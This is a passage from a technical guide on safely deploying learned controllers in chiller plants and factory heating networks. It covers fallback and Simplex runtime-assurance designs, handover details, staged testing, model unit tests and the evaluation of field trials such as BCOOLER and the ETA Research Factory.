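Constraints that are each sensible can together rule out every action the model could take. Suppose the water must stay below 45°F, the chiller setpoint is 48°F after a mild night, and another rule allows the setpoint to change by only 1°F per cycle. As the day warms up, every permitted setpoint leads to water above 45°F, so the software rejects them all. Luo and colleagues report that conflicting constraints left BCOOLER with no permitted action in some cycles. Control then returned to the building's ordinary rules while the engineers traced the conflicting constraints and worked with Trane to correct them.

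Other mistakes were less obvious because the model kept running, but with too little freedom. The engineers found these by regularly comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times, the old rules had taken an action that the model would also have chosen if the constraints had allowed it. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. An owner can look for such errors before running the model by checking the proposed constraints against a year of archived readings. If the existing controller often broke a limit, the limit is probably wrong, unless people minded, in which case the plant already had a problem before the model was added.

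### Two ways of returning control to the model

By default, the old rules ran the whole plant. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the automation system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the old rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a software bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action. Either the developers or Trane could also turn the model off by hand if its recommendations worried them, and it then stayed off until Trane flipped the switch again.

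The ETA Research Factory, a test site of the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany, uses the opposite return rule. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model that runs the factory's heating network. The network has a boiler, two combined heat and power units that burn gas to make heat and electricity, and a storage tank that the model can charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the consumers, and the model cannot control it directly.

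Every three minutes the model sends its choices to an interface on the factory's programmable logic controller, where they overwrite the decisions of the supervisory rules, such as which unit should run and at what temperature. The local control on the same device stays active and operates the pumps and valves in the right order. The model chooses among three settings for each of four components, or 81 combinations, which is far fewer than BCOOLER has. The engineers also blocked any choice that would stop a heat and power unit within three hours of starting it, because frequent starts wear it out.

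During production, the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves that range, the old rules take over until it returns, and then the model resumes control automatically.

| | BCOOLER | ETA Research Factory |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the fallback | A large constraint violation, no permitted action, or a person's decision | Buffer temperature outside its permitted range |
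| What takes over | The building's chiller-plant rules | The supervisory rules on the factory's controller |
| How the model returns | After a manual shutdown, only when Trane flips the switch | Automatically, once the temperature is back in range |

Automatic return to the model suits a temporary disturbance, such as an unusually large demand for heat. It keeps the model working at night without taking up staff time. But if the model itself caused the violation, it may cause another as soon as it resumes, and control will switch back and forth between the two controllers. Requiring someone to switch back to the model manually ensures that somebody knows about the fallback and can investigate. However, a trivial fault on a Friday evening can then leave the model idle all weekend, and staff who have to reset it every day will soon do so without investigating.

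A combined rule avoids most of these problems. The model could resume by itself after the first fallback of the day and need a person to restart it after the second. The threshold for returning to the model should be some way inside the limit that triggers the fallback. If the rules take over above 85 °C, the model might resume only below 80 °C. The laboratory plant described earlier similarly uses separate loads for switching to its larger chiller and back.

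The ETA fallback is also limited because it responds to extreme temperatures but not to poor service. In production, the target supply temperature is 70 °C, measured at the top of the buffer. The model can miss that target for hours while the middle of the tank stays above 45 °C, and in the real-world trial it fell further short of the target than the old rules did. CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to set both performance and safety thresholds for returning to a non-AI system. At a site like this one, a performance threshold could be an average shortfall of more than 2 °C over several hours.

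### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientists had studied this arrangement, called the "simplex architecture", long before anyone proposed using neural networks to control chillers. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Lui Sha then set out the idea in a 2001 paper on using simplicity to control complexity.

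A Simplex system has three parts. A high-performance controller runs the process most of the time, although nobody can prove that it is safe. A simpler high-assurance controller can keep the process safe, perhaps less efficiently. A decision module monitors the process and the high-performance controller's commands, and switches to the simpler controller when those commands might lead to danger. The module can also switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains.

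The Boeing 777 applies the same principle. It has a sophisticated normal flight controller and an old, well-understood secondary one. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller could still stabilise it.

Engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). An owner who adds a learned model to a working plant is in a similar situation. The existing controller can serve as the backup, but the owner has to add a decision module. The module's switching rule has to suit the particular system, so the owner cannot buy one ready-made.

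### When the switch has to act

The decision module must act while the backup can still recover. Suppose a server room must stay below 32 °C. If cooling falls short, the room warms by at most 0.3 °C a minute. The module checks the temperature every five minutes, and the old rules need 4.5 minutes to bring another chiller into operation and stop the warming. The thermometer may read up to 0.5 °C too low. The latest safe trigger is then:

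trigger = limit − fastest warming × (time between checks + time to recover) − sensor error

trigger = 32 − 0.3 × (5 + 4.5) − 0.5 = 28.65 °C

If the module waited for a reading of 32 °C, the room could pass 35 °C before the old rules brought it under control, even if every part worked as designed. The module does not have to run on the model's five-minute cycle. Checking once a minute would raise the trigger to 29.85 °C and let the model use a wider range of temperatures, and a faster check is usually easy to set up.

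The general version of this calculation uses the recoverable region, which is the set of conditions from which the backup can keep the process within its limits. In the example, this region includes every true temperature from which the old rules can still keep the room below 32 °C. At each step, the module predicts where the model's next command could take the process. If every plausible outcome lies inside the recoverable region, the module allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

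This guarantees that the process always stays within its limits, however badly the model behaves, and proving it doesn't require understanding the neural network. The process starts inside the region, and any command the module accepts leaves it there. When the module rejects a command, the backup can keep the process safe, because the region is defined as the set of states from which it can do so.

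Working out the region is the difficult part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) groups the existing methods by how much they calculate while the system is running. Some derive a formula beforehand, so the module only has to predict one control period ahead. Others calculate during operation where the process could go, and some of these use a stored safe plan if the calculation takes too long. A third approach stores a fixed approximation of the region. This runs on very modest hardware, but the approximation has to be cautious, so the backup takes over more often than necessary.

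The trigger in the server-room example is a fixed approximation. It always assumes the fastest warming, even on a cold night with half the servers idle. This is usually good enough for a building, and staff can check the arithmetic by hand. A plant with many interacting limits may gain more from calculating the trigger during operation, and there is time to do this if the process changes over minutes.

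### What the guarantee assumes

The argument fails if the process can change faster than the engineers assumed. If the owner installs more servers and the room warms by 0.6 °C a minute, the 28.65 °C trigger comes too late, and the software will not show this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the related point that a Simplex layer should let the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind it still hold. A plant can do this by monitoring those assumptions, for instance by raising an alarm whenever the room warms faster than the calculation allows.

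The recoverable region also depends on which equipment is available. When a chiller is out for maintenance, the old rules have less cooling to work with and take longer to recover, so the region shrinks. The trigger should then move to match, or the model should stay off until the chiller is back. If the maintenance schedule isn't linked to the model's limits, those limits can be wrong even when they were calculated carefully.

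A second controller does not help much if the same fault disables both. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to shared faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two networks trained on the same data could fail in the same conditions. A backup based on a different method, such as a written rule, is less likely to make the same mistakes as the model. It can still share the model's sensors, so the most important measurement should have a second sensor that only the decision module and the backup use.

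Neither BCOOLER nor the ETA factory meets the full Simplex conditions. In both, the automatic fallback acts only after a measurement has crossed a limit. BCOOLER predicts the effects of an action before choosing it, but its predictions are learned and don't provide verified bounds. Its backup, the old rules, also broke some of the constraints during the trials. This is acceptable when crossing a limit makes offices slightly warm and separate cutouts protect the machines, but it would not be if a vessel might burst at the limit.

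### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers have turned the Simplex idea into a published standard. They call the approach runtime assurance because it keeps a function safe while it operates, instead of proving beforehand that it will always behave correctly. The current edition is ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot.

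Nagarajan and colleagues, who include the chair of the working group, described the parts while the new edition was being finalised. The untrusted software is called the complex function. It is surrounded by an input manager that checks incoming data for validity and consistency, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. The monitor can watch the complex function directly or watch only the aircraft's behaviour. All the surrounding parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job requires, so a monitor written as a quick script is not enough if a mistake in that job could be catastrophic.

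The working group also asks designers to define coverage. For every condition in which the complex function may operate, there must be a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to develop it or prohibit operation in that condition.

The coverage rule also applies well to industrial plants. Some chiller plants can use free cooling, in which cold outdoor air cools the water and the chillers' compressors stay off. If the old rules have never reliably handled the change from free cooling back to the compressors, they are not an adequate backup for that change. The engineers should then fix the rules first or bar the model from free cooling.

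ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function. The butadiene column at Yokkaichi would qualify, since operators there have to adjust the valves by hand if they stop the model. But the recovery time must then include the time a person needs to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act. If recovery takes ten minutes instead of 4.5, the server-room trigger falls from 28.65 to 27 °C. If recovery takes so long that the trigger lies far inside the normal operating range, the model can hardly run, and a person is too slow to be the only backup for that process.

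With runtime assurance, the safety case depends on the parts surrounding the complex function, so ASTM expects that developers can update that function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. An industrial owner who retrains a model often could similarly avoid repeating the whole safety analysis each time, provided the limits, the monitor and the backup stay the same. The owner would still need to test whether each new version performs well.

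### Handing over without a jolt

A takeover can disturb the process. Suppose the model has set the chilled water to 8 °C, and the old rules would choose 10 °C. With the gains of the laboratory loop described earlier, an immediate change of 2 °C moves the mixing valve by 15.5% of its full travel in one step, and other loops then react. If the controller instead raises the setpoint by 0.25 °C each minute, the change takes eight minutes, and each step moves the valve by about 2% before the slower integral correction.

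A different problem appears when the model commands a valve directly and the old PID controller keeps calculating in the background. Its integral term adds up an error that the controller has no power to correct. Suppose the model holds the valve at 0.70, while the water stays 0.5 °C above the old controller's setpoint for an hour. In the laboratory loop, the integral term would grow to:

0.008 × (0.5 / 19.4) × 3,600 = 0.74

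When the old controller took over, it would add this to the resting position of 0.50 and a proportional term of 0.04. The sum is 1.28, so the valve would jump from 0.70 to fully open.

Control engineers prevent this with tracking, also known as bumpless transfer. While the old controller is idle, its software keeps resetting the integral term so that the calculated output equals the actual valve position. Here the integral term must be 0.70 − 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.16. When the old controller takes over, it starts at 0.70 and moves the valve gradually from there. A model that writes only setpoints avoids this problem because the PID loops below it keep running.

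The old controller also needs correct timer values when it takes over. If the model starts a chiller at 14:00 and the old rules take over at 14:10, they must count the ten minutes the machine has already run. Otherwise they may stop it at once and break the two-hour minimum run time. The simplest solution is to keep run times, start counts and minimum intervals in the existing controller and let the model read them. Both controllers then work from the same record, which survives if the model's computer fails.

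In an emergency, a gradual transfer may be too slow. An eight-minute ramp adds eight minutes to the recovery time, so the trigger in the server-room example would have to be another 2.4 °C lower. Engineers can use the ramp for planned handovers and let the old controller act at full speed when a safety limit is close.

### Lost connections and old readings

A model in a remote data centre cannot report that its own connection has failed, so the equipment on site has to detect the failure. A common method is a heartbeat, a number that the model's software increases in every cycle. The local controller restarts a timer whenever the number changes. If updates are due every five minutes, for example, the controller might return to its own rules when the timer reaches 11 minutes, because two updates have then failed to arrive.

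Without such a timer, the last setpoint stays in the controller's memory. In a large building this is harmless for a few minutes, and it avoids a needless fallback after a brief network fault. Over several hours it is dangerous, because a setpoint chosen on a cool morning may leave the building short of cooling in the afternoon while every screen shows normal operation. Commands should also carry the time the model calculated them, so that the controller can reject a batch delayed in the network.

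Old data can cause the same kind of error in the other direction. If a measurement was missing from the current five-minute window and the gap was short, BCOOLER used an earlier value from the same sensor. This keeps the model running, but if the water was at 43°F twenty minutes ago and has warmed since, the networks will start from the wrong temperature. The spread between their predictions may not reveal the error, since all ten receive the same old value.

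Each signal therefore needs its own maximum age. An outdoor temperature from 20 minutes ago is usually still useful, but a water flow reading that old may not show that a pump has since stopped. Luo and colleagues also encountered sensors that jumped, got stuck on one value or gave physically impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only by watching BCOOLER closely or investigating why it had lost control of the plant. A stuck sensor is hard to catch with an age limit because its timestamps are new even though its value never changes. It also helps to compare the sensor with a related measurement that should be changing.

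The safety monitor should not treat a filled-in value as a fresh reading. An estimate is often better than nothing for a model that saves energy, but the monitor has to detect danger, so a missing critical reading is itself a reason to fall back to the old controller.

### Limits on how fast commands can change

BCOOLER could change each adjustable command only in steps between a minimum and a maximum size. It generated most of its candidates close to the previous command, for fine adjustments, and a few further away. The step limits reduce wear on the equipment and give people time to notice when the model starts moving commands in an odd direction. A faulty model could move a chiller setpoint from 42 to 52°F in a single cycle if there were no limit, but would need 50 minutes with a limit of 1°F per cycle.

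The limit should also exist in the local controller, so that it still holds if the model's software fails or an attacker takes control of it. The limit should not apply to the old controller when it takes over. Otherwise the old controller would have to move just as slowly, and repairing the damage would take almost as long as the model took to cause it.

Limiting the size of each step does not stop a model's output from going up and down repeatedly, so engineers often also limit the number of changes per hour. The two-hour rule for chillers and the three-hour minimum for the heat and power units serve this purpose. Once either rule locks a machine on or off, the model cannot correct a mistake with that machine until the time is up, and the safety calculation must include this delay. The backup may need permission to break the rule to avoid breaching a safety limit.

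### Keeping the network connection narrow

A model that sends setpoints, unlike one that only monitors the plant, needs a path back into the control network, and an attacker could use that path. For data that must cross into business networks, CISA and its partners suggest one-way transfers through intermediate storage that staff can audit.

If the model runs on a computer inside the control network, its output does not have to be sent in from outside. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether their product can operate on site without constant access to the vendor's cloud. An owner who runs the model on site has to maintain that computer and find a safe way to bring in each retrained version.

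If the model must run elsewhere, the local controller can fetch its recommendations from an intermediate server. The model's software writes the 12 numbers there, and the controller reads them at fixed intervals, checks each against its limits and ignores everything else. An attacker who took over the model could send bad setpoints within the permitted range, but could not log in to the controller or change its program. The limits are therefore a security measure, and the engineers should work out what would happen if an attacker held the worst permitted combination of setpoints for a day.

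The agencies also recommend that logs identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. Otherwise, staff investigating a strange setpoint cannot tell whether the model, the old rules or a colleague entered it.

### Functional-safety standards for AI

Functional safety is the engineering discipline for systems that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as an automatic shutdown. BSI, the British standards body, explains in its proposal for a new functional safety standard that the established ones do not fully cover AI. ASTM wrote F3269 for aircraft, so it does not fill this gap for industry.

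The main published international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It describes risks and methods for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and for AI that helps engineers design safety functions. Most of the arrangements in this section belong to the second group, because the model is used to save energy and conventional equipment keeps the process safe. As a technical report, TR 5469 gives information but does not set requirements that a company can be certified against.

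ISO/IEC is preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, and registered its first part as a project in May 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the page for that part from the German standards body DIN, the first part will set requirements for the same three uses and is meant to work together with the existing functional-safety standards. The third part will contain application examples. In June 2026, its project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed it at the committee stage and listed no publication. The voting and comment period had closed in April.

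An owner should be suspicious of a vendor who cites a draft of TS 22440 as proof of compliance, since requirements can change before publication. It is more useful to ask which conventional safety functions remain in place, whether they work with the model disconnected, and how they meet the functional-safety standards that already apply to the plant.

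## Testing the model before and after it goes live

A reliable fallback limits the harm from a bad model, but the owner still needs evidence that the model is better than the old controller. Engineers gather this evidence in stages, each bringing the model closer to running the real plant.

| Stage | What happens | What the model must show to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay of past data | The model processes archived readings that engineers kept out of its training | Accurate predictions, and a realistic response when a command changes |
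| 2. Simulation | The model controls a simulated plant | Stable control through heat waves, pump failures and faulty sensors |
| 3. Hardware in the loop | The site's real controller exchanges signals with a simulated plant or a small test rig | Correct units and timing, and a fallback that works for every trigger |
| 4. Shadow mode | The model runs on live data, and software only records its outputs | Weeks of punctual outputs within limits, with large differences from the old rules explained |
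| 5. Advisory mode | Operators accept or reject the model's recommendations | Few rejections, and an answer to each serious objection |
| 6. Limited live control | The model runs part of the plant, or all of it on some days | A measured gain over the old rules with no loss of service |
| 7. Full use | The model runs the plant in all approved conditions | The same results through every season |

CISA and its partners recommend a similar order, starting with quick, simplified tests, moving to realistic ones with real hardware, and using the production plant only after enough testing elsewhere. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that engineers should test the monitoring and the return to the old controller before full use. Some projects have to skip a stage. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, so before BCOOLER went live they relied heavily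 on what they could learn from archived data.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, engineers run the model on old readings and record what it would have done at each point. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) does this with past production batches. At each step, the controller receives the plant's actual state and calculates an action, which the engineers compare with the one the plant took. Replay puts no product at risk and suits plants where raw materials vary too much to repeat a batch under the same conditions.

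Replaying archived data through a model can expose a bad model, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a good one would save, because the archive contains only the results of the old actions. If the model would have raised a setpoint at 10:00, the reading at 10:05 still reflects the lower one. Any estimate of savings therefore relies on a prediction of what would have happened. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimated that a data centre could have saved between 13.4 and 82.1 MWh of cooling energy in 2023, depending on how strictly the analysis filtered the proposed changes.

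### Why a low prediction error can hide a useless controller

A model can predict a plant's energy use accurately without having learned how its own commands affect it. Suppose a plant's energy use over 15 minutes, in kWh, is:

energy = 50 + 0.2 × load − 3 × (setpoint − 44)

The load is in tons of cooling (one ton is about 3.5 kW) and the setpoint is in °F. If the old rules always kept the setpoint at 44°F, the last term is zero throughout the archive, and a model that has learned only "50 + 0.2 × load" predicts every archived reading perfectly. At a load of 400 tons, it predicts 130 kWh whatever the setpoint, which is correct at 44°F, but the true figure at 46°F is 124 kWh. Because its prediction doesn't change with the setpoint, the model can't be used to choose one.

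BCOOLER's early models often ignored the commands completely and relied on the other readings, even though their prediction error was low. The engineers found this by varying the commands and watching the predictions. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of data from the old rules, which always responded to the same conditions in the same way and left many commands unchanged.

Commands that do vary can also mislead a model. If the old rules start a second pump only on hot days, the archive shows high energy use whenever two pumps run, and the model cannot easily separate the effect of the second pump from that of the heat. More data collected under the same rules will not help much. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy with the energy a system saves, so an owner should not accept a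 vendor's accuracy figure as evidence of savings.

### BCOOLER's model unit tests

Programmers use the term "unit test" for a small automatic check on one part of a program. Luo and colleagues applied the idea to the relationships that a model should have learned:

1. They asked cooling experts how a command should affect the plant, and checked the answer against archived data from comparable conditions.
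2. They picked a real situation from the data, such as chillers running with a setpoint of 42°F.
3. They changed one command, for example by 0.5°F up or down, and kept all other inputs the same.
4. They compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected.

One relationship was between the number of chillers and their energy use. In mild weather, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. A model that predicted the same energy use for one chiller as for two failed the test.

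The engineers eventually had a few dozen relationships and too many individual tests to inspect by hand, so they combined them into a single score:

score = average over relationships of (average over cases of |predicted change − expected change| / scale)

A lower score is better. The scale, usually the standard deviation of the expected trend, makes relationships with different units comparable. For energy, the engineers chose a constant by hand instead, because weather caused most of the variation.

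Suppose there are two relationships with one case each. In the first, the expected change is −3, the model predicts −1 and the scale is 2, which gives an error of 1.0. In the second, the expected change is 10, the model predicts 8 and the scale is 5, which gives an error of 0.4. The score is the mean of the two errors, 0.7. A model that predicted no change in response to either command would score 1.75, however well it predicted the archived data.

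This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve it, the engineers used only the relevant commands and readings for each group of predictions. They also stopped training on data from the old rules. They had about ten times as much of this data as they had from BCOOLER, but BCOOLER's occasional exploratory actions had produced a much greater variety of commands. The engineers accepted that some of these changes increased the ordinary prediction error.

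*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in preparing to control a heat pump in a house in Indiana. The researchers simulated an hour of full heating with each candidate model. They chose one with an average temperature error of 0.64 °C because several candidates with lower errors greatly underestimated how much the house would warm up. Their training data also contained mostly constant setpoints.

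The expected answers in unit tests come from the experts and the archive, so the tests can show that a model has missed something people already know but cannot confirm a strategy the experts have never tried. Luo and colleagues also could not measure how much the tests improved the live results, because that would have required running different versions side by side for longer than the trials allowed.

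### Simulation and hardware in the loop

A simulator lets engineers try failures they would never cause on purpose in a working plant. EISKIG, a German research project on industrial cooling, required a simulated copy of each plant to show stable, reproducible behaviour in many scenarios before any transfer to the real plant, according to *AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* (2026).

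A simulator is less useful for predicting savings. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) notes that even the best building models often have energy errors of 15% or more, about the size of the savings researchers hope to find. It also reviews 12 field trials of heating control. Among those that controlled whole buildings, cost savings averaged 15% when researchers compared the new controller with measurements of an old one, and 26% when they compared it with a simulation. The trials differed in other ways too, but the gap is a good reason to prefer a measured baseline.

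Hardware-in-the-loop tests check for faults in the connection between the model and the equipment. *LC-Opt* (2025), a paper on a simulator for liquid cooling in data centres, describes plans to run such tests on a small physical cooling rig before the model enters shadow mode in a real data centre.

The house in Indiana had several faults of this kind. The researchers' software planned how much power the heat pump should use, but the thermostat accepted only temperature setpoints in steps of 0.5 °C. The thermostat relied on its own sensor in a different part of the house, so it sometimes stopped the heating too early. Failures in outside software connections and the measurement system interrupted the trial five times, for about seven days in all. Mulayim and colleagues also warn that if a command is lost but logged as carried out, a model that keeps learning will learn from a false example.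 They recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat. Engineers can test all of this on a bench with a real thermostat and a simulated house.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the model receives live readings and calculates its outputs on time, but the old system keeps running the process. Hospitals often call this a silent trial. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in the British health service where radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's findings. Staff reviewed the findings afterwards and used the results to choose the settings and prepare the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

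According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, a silent trial can test the AI's accuracy on new cases, its speed and its compatibility with the hospital's data, and can reveal possible failures. It cannot directly show whether the AI reduces anyone's workload. Procedures for these trials vary, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on clinical AI, reports that healthcare has no formal guidance on them and that researchers use different terms for them.

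Shadow mode is a thorough test of accuracy for a model that only raises alarms, because staff can later check which alarms were right. It is a weaker test for a model that writes setpoints. The old controller still chooses every action, so the model is tested only on states that the old rules produced, not on the results of its own setpoints. The test may therefore miss an error that would build up over six hours of live control.

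*BALLAST* (2026) proposes unusually specific test thresholds for its security software, which keeps changing parts of a control system so that attackers cannot rely on what they have learned about it. At a new site, the software would first spend 14 days in shadow mode, and its prediction error would have to stay below 0.1 on its own scale for seven days in a row. It would then make changes for 14 days at half the normal frequency and with twice the usual safety margin. It would pass only if it completed 5,000 changes without a violation.

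These thresholds are a proposal with no record of use at other sites, but an owner could adapt them. A model that acts every five minutes needs just over 17 days to complete 5,000 cycles. If violations occurred independently in 0.06% of cycles, or about once every six days, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 5,000 cycles. The number of cycles without a violation therefore matters less than whether they included a heat wave, a chiller failure or a busy Monday morning.

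### Advisory mode and the operators' verdict

In advisory mode, as in the six-month stage at ENEOS Materials, operators also judge the model, and they can reject one that has passed every numerical test. In *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe car-part production lines where their company, Liveline Technologies, uses learned models to choose setpoints. In a six-month test at one factory, operators overrode 23% of the models that had met all the accuracy and stability thresholds. The sample was only 15 models, and 23% of 15 is not a whole number, so the figure is rough.

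To avoid such conflicts, the company usually gives half the weight in a model's score to a penalty for departing from the setpoints that operators normally use. This probably reduces overrides, but it also penalises useful new strategies. BCOOLER saved energy partly by making the water from the cooling towers colder than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but less in the chillers. A strong penalty for unfamiliar settings could have eliminated that strategy. It is better to find out why operators reject a recommendation before deciding whether the model or the operators should change.

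### The two BCOOLER trials

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review by Wang and Hong, in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had tested a controller in a real building. The two BCOOLER trials are especially useful because they did this for three months each.

BCOOLER and the old rules alternated daily. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once every two weeks. The engineers discarded the first two hours after each handover, when the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions. They then sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band.

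The following example uses invented figures:

| Band | Hours | Old rules | Model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, low load | 300 | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot, high load | 100 | 400 kW | 388 kW | 3% |

Averaging the percentages by time gives a saving of 12%. But the model saved 10,200 of the 100,000 kWh that the old rules would have used over these 400 hours, or 10.2%. An owner who pays for electricity by the kilowatt-hour should use the 10.2% figure. The difference matters for a controller like BCOOLER, which saved more in cool weather and at low loads. On hot days the machines ran close to full capacity, so it had fewer choices.

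BCOOLER achieved its savings of 9% and 13% while meeting the comfort constraints about as well as the old rules did. Trane had tuned the old rules before the trials, so they were harder to beat than the rules in many plants would be. But both trials took place as the seasons changed, so BCOOLER is less well tested in midwinter and midsummer. Luo and colleagues published a timeline for one trial, during which the savings grew. They suggest more training data, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons, but cannot separate their effects.

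They give no margin of error for either figure. In *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, Liu and Zhong (2026) study trials that alternate a whole system between two treatments. They say the main difficulties are a small number of periods, seasonal change and effects that carry over from one period to the next. They also provide a test for whether carryover effects last longer than the experimenters assumed. Two-hour periods may be long enough for a chiller plant, but a building with a large storage tank could need periods of a day.

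An owner can make the analysis easier by choosing at random which controller goes first in each pair of days. If the model made no difference, its day would be equally likely to be the better or the worse one in each pair. The chance of it doing better in every pair by luck would be 1 in 4 with two pairs and 1 in 32, or about 3%, with five. A three-month trial has about 45 pairs, enough to detect a modest saving even if the model does worse on some days.

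### Simulated and real results at the ETA factory

Lademann and colleagues compared a learned model with the old rules over 90 simulated days and three real days at the ETA Research Factory. The temperature shortfall is in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

| Measure | Simulation: old rules | Simulation: model | Real: old rules | Real: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
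| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the model cut costs by 18% and supplied heat slightly better than the old rules. In the factory, it raised costs by about 4% and fell much further short of the target temperature. The engineers had calibrated the simulator against real measurements, and over two days its totals differed from the real ones by only 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the calibrated values were at the edge of their permitted ranges, a sign that something in the simulator or the measurements was wrong.

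The model also behaved oddly in both simulation and the real test. It kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, never used the second heat and power unit, and did not take advantage of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attribute this mainly to missing forecasts and to a training score that gave too little weight to later rewards. Reviewing the model's decisions in simulation could have revealed the problem before the real test.

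Three days are enough to show that the connection works and that the model can run the network without losing control. They can also reveal a large failure. The shortfall of 3.5 K is probably real, because the factory imposed the same heat demand on both controllers and a buffer tank's starting temperature is unlikely to affect it for as long as three days.

The cost difference of 0.3 ct/kWh is much less certain. The storage tanks did not start at the same temperatures in both tests, and a warm tank provides heat that the factory does not have to buy. For example, 5,000 litres of water that start 10 °C warmer contain an extra 58 kWh. If the factory used 1,500 kWh of heat over three days, that would be almost 4% of the total, about as large as the cost difference. Lademann and colleagues express costs per kilowatt-hour to compare tests with different starting conditions and lengths, but this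 cannot show how much the result would vary if they repeated the test. The three-day results are a good reason not to give this model full control, but they don't establish that it would cost more over a year.

A fuller comparison by the same group, accepted by *Advances in Applied Energy*, also covers two other kinds of controller. One plans ahead with a mathematical model of the plant, and the other uses competing bids from the machines to decide which of them supply heat. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides the data from the simulated and real experiments, so other researchers can check the results.

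### Field trials elsewhere

The EISKIG project, which Lademann coordinated, had better results in working plants. The drug company Merck used 21% less electricity for cooling during the first three months, and the data-centre company Equinix saved at least a fifth over about four months. These trials were much longer than the ETA factory trial, but the project's account does not explain how the companies allowed for differences in weather and load.

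At Equinix the AI was active 76% of the time, and the account assumes that it would have saved more if it had been on all the time. That would be true if the plant was running normally during the other 24%, but if staff turned the AI off when the plant was hard to control, the extra savings could be small. A trial report should list every hour when the model was off and give the reason.

The month-long trial in Indiana shows how a controller can save energy by making a house less comfortable. After adjustment for outdoor temperature, the learned controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant setpoint (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). But it kept the house at 18.3 °C on average, against 19.9 °C with the constant setpoint, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for the cooler rooms, the saving was about 8% (interval 4.1% to 11.9%).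 They had collected the constant-setpoint data two winters earlier, so other changes in the house could also have affected the result.

Langner, Kovačević and colleagues avoided the problem of changing weather in another way. In *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, they compared heating controllers in three identical buildings in Germany. Few owners have identical buildings, but an owner with several similar production lines could do the same and swap the controllers halfway through to allow for hidden differences between the lines.

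A learned model can perform worse than an ideal controller in simulation and still improve on the controller a building already has. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a trial by Silvestri and colleagues in a building that heats and cools its rooms through the concrete structure. In simulation, their learned controller used 29% more energy than an ideal planning controller. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled the temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Because the learned controller was compared with a different controller in each case, these results don't show that the simulator was wrong.

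### A sample acceptance sheet

At Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, the machine experts and the operations department must agree on what an automation should achieve before it goes into operation, according to *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026). An acceptance sheet puts such an agreement in writing. The owner should fill in the thresholds before the first live day, because people who have already seen a promising result may be tempted to relax them.

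The sheet below is for an imaginary office campus with a chilled-water plant. The names are invented, and another plant would need different numbers.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Model unit tests | Score no more than half that of a model that ignores its commands |
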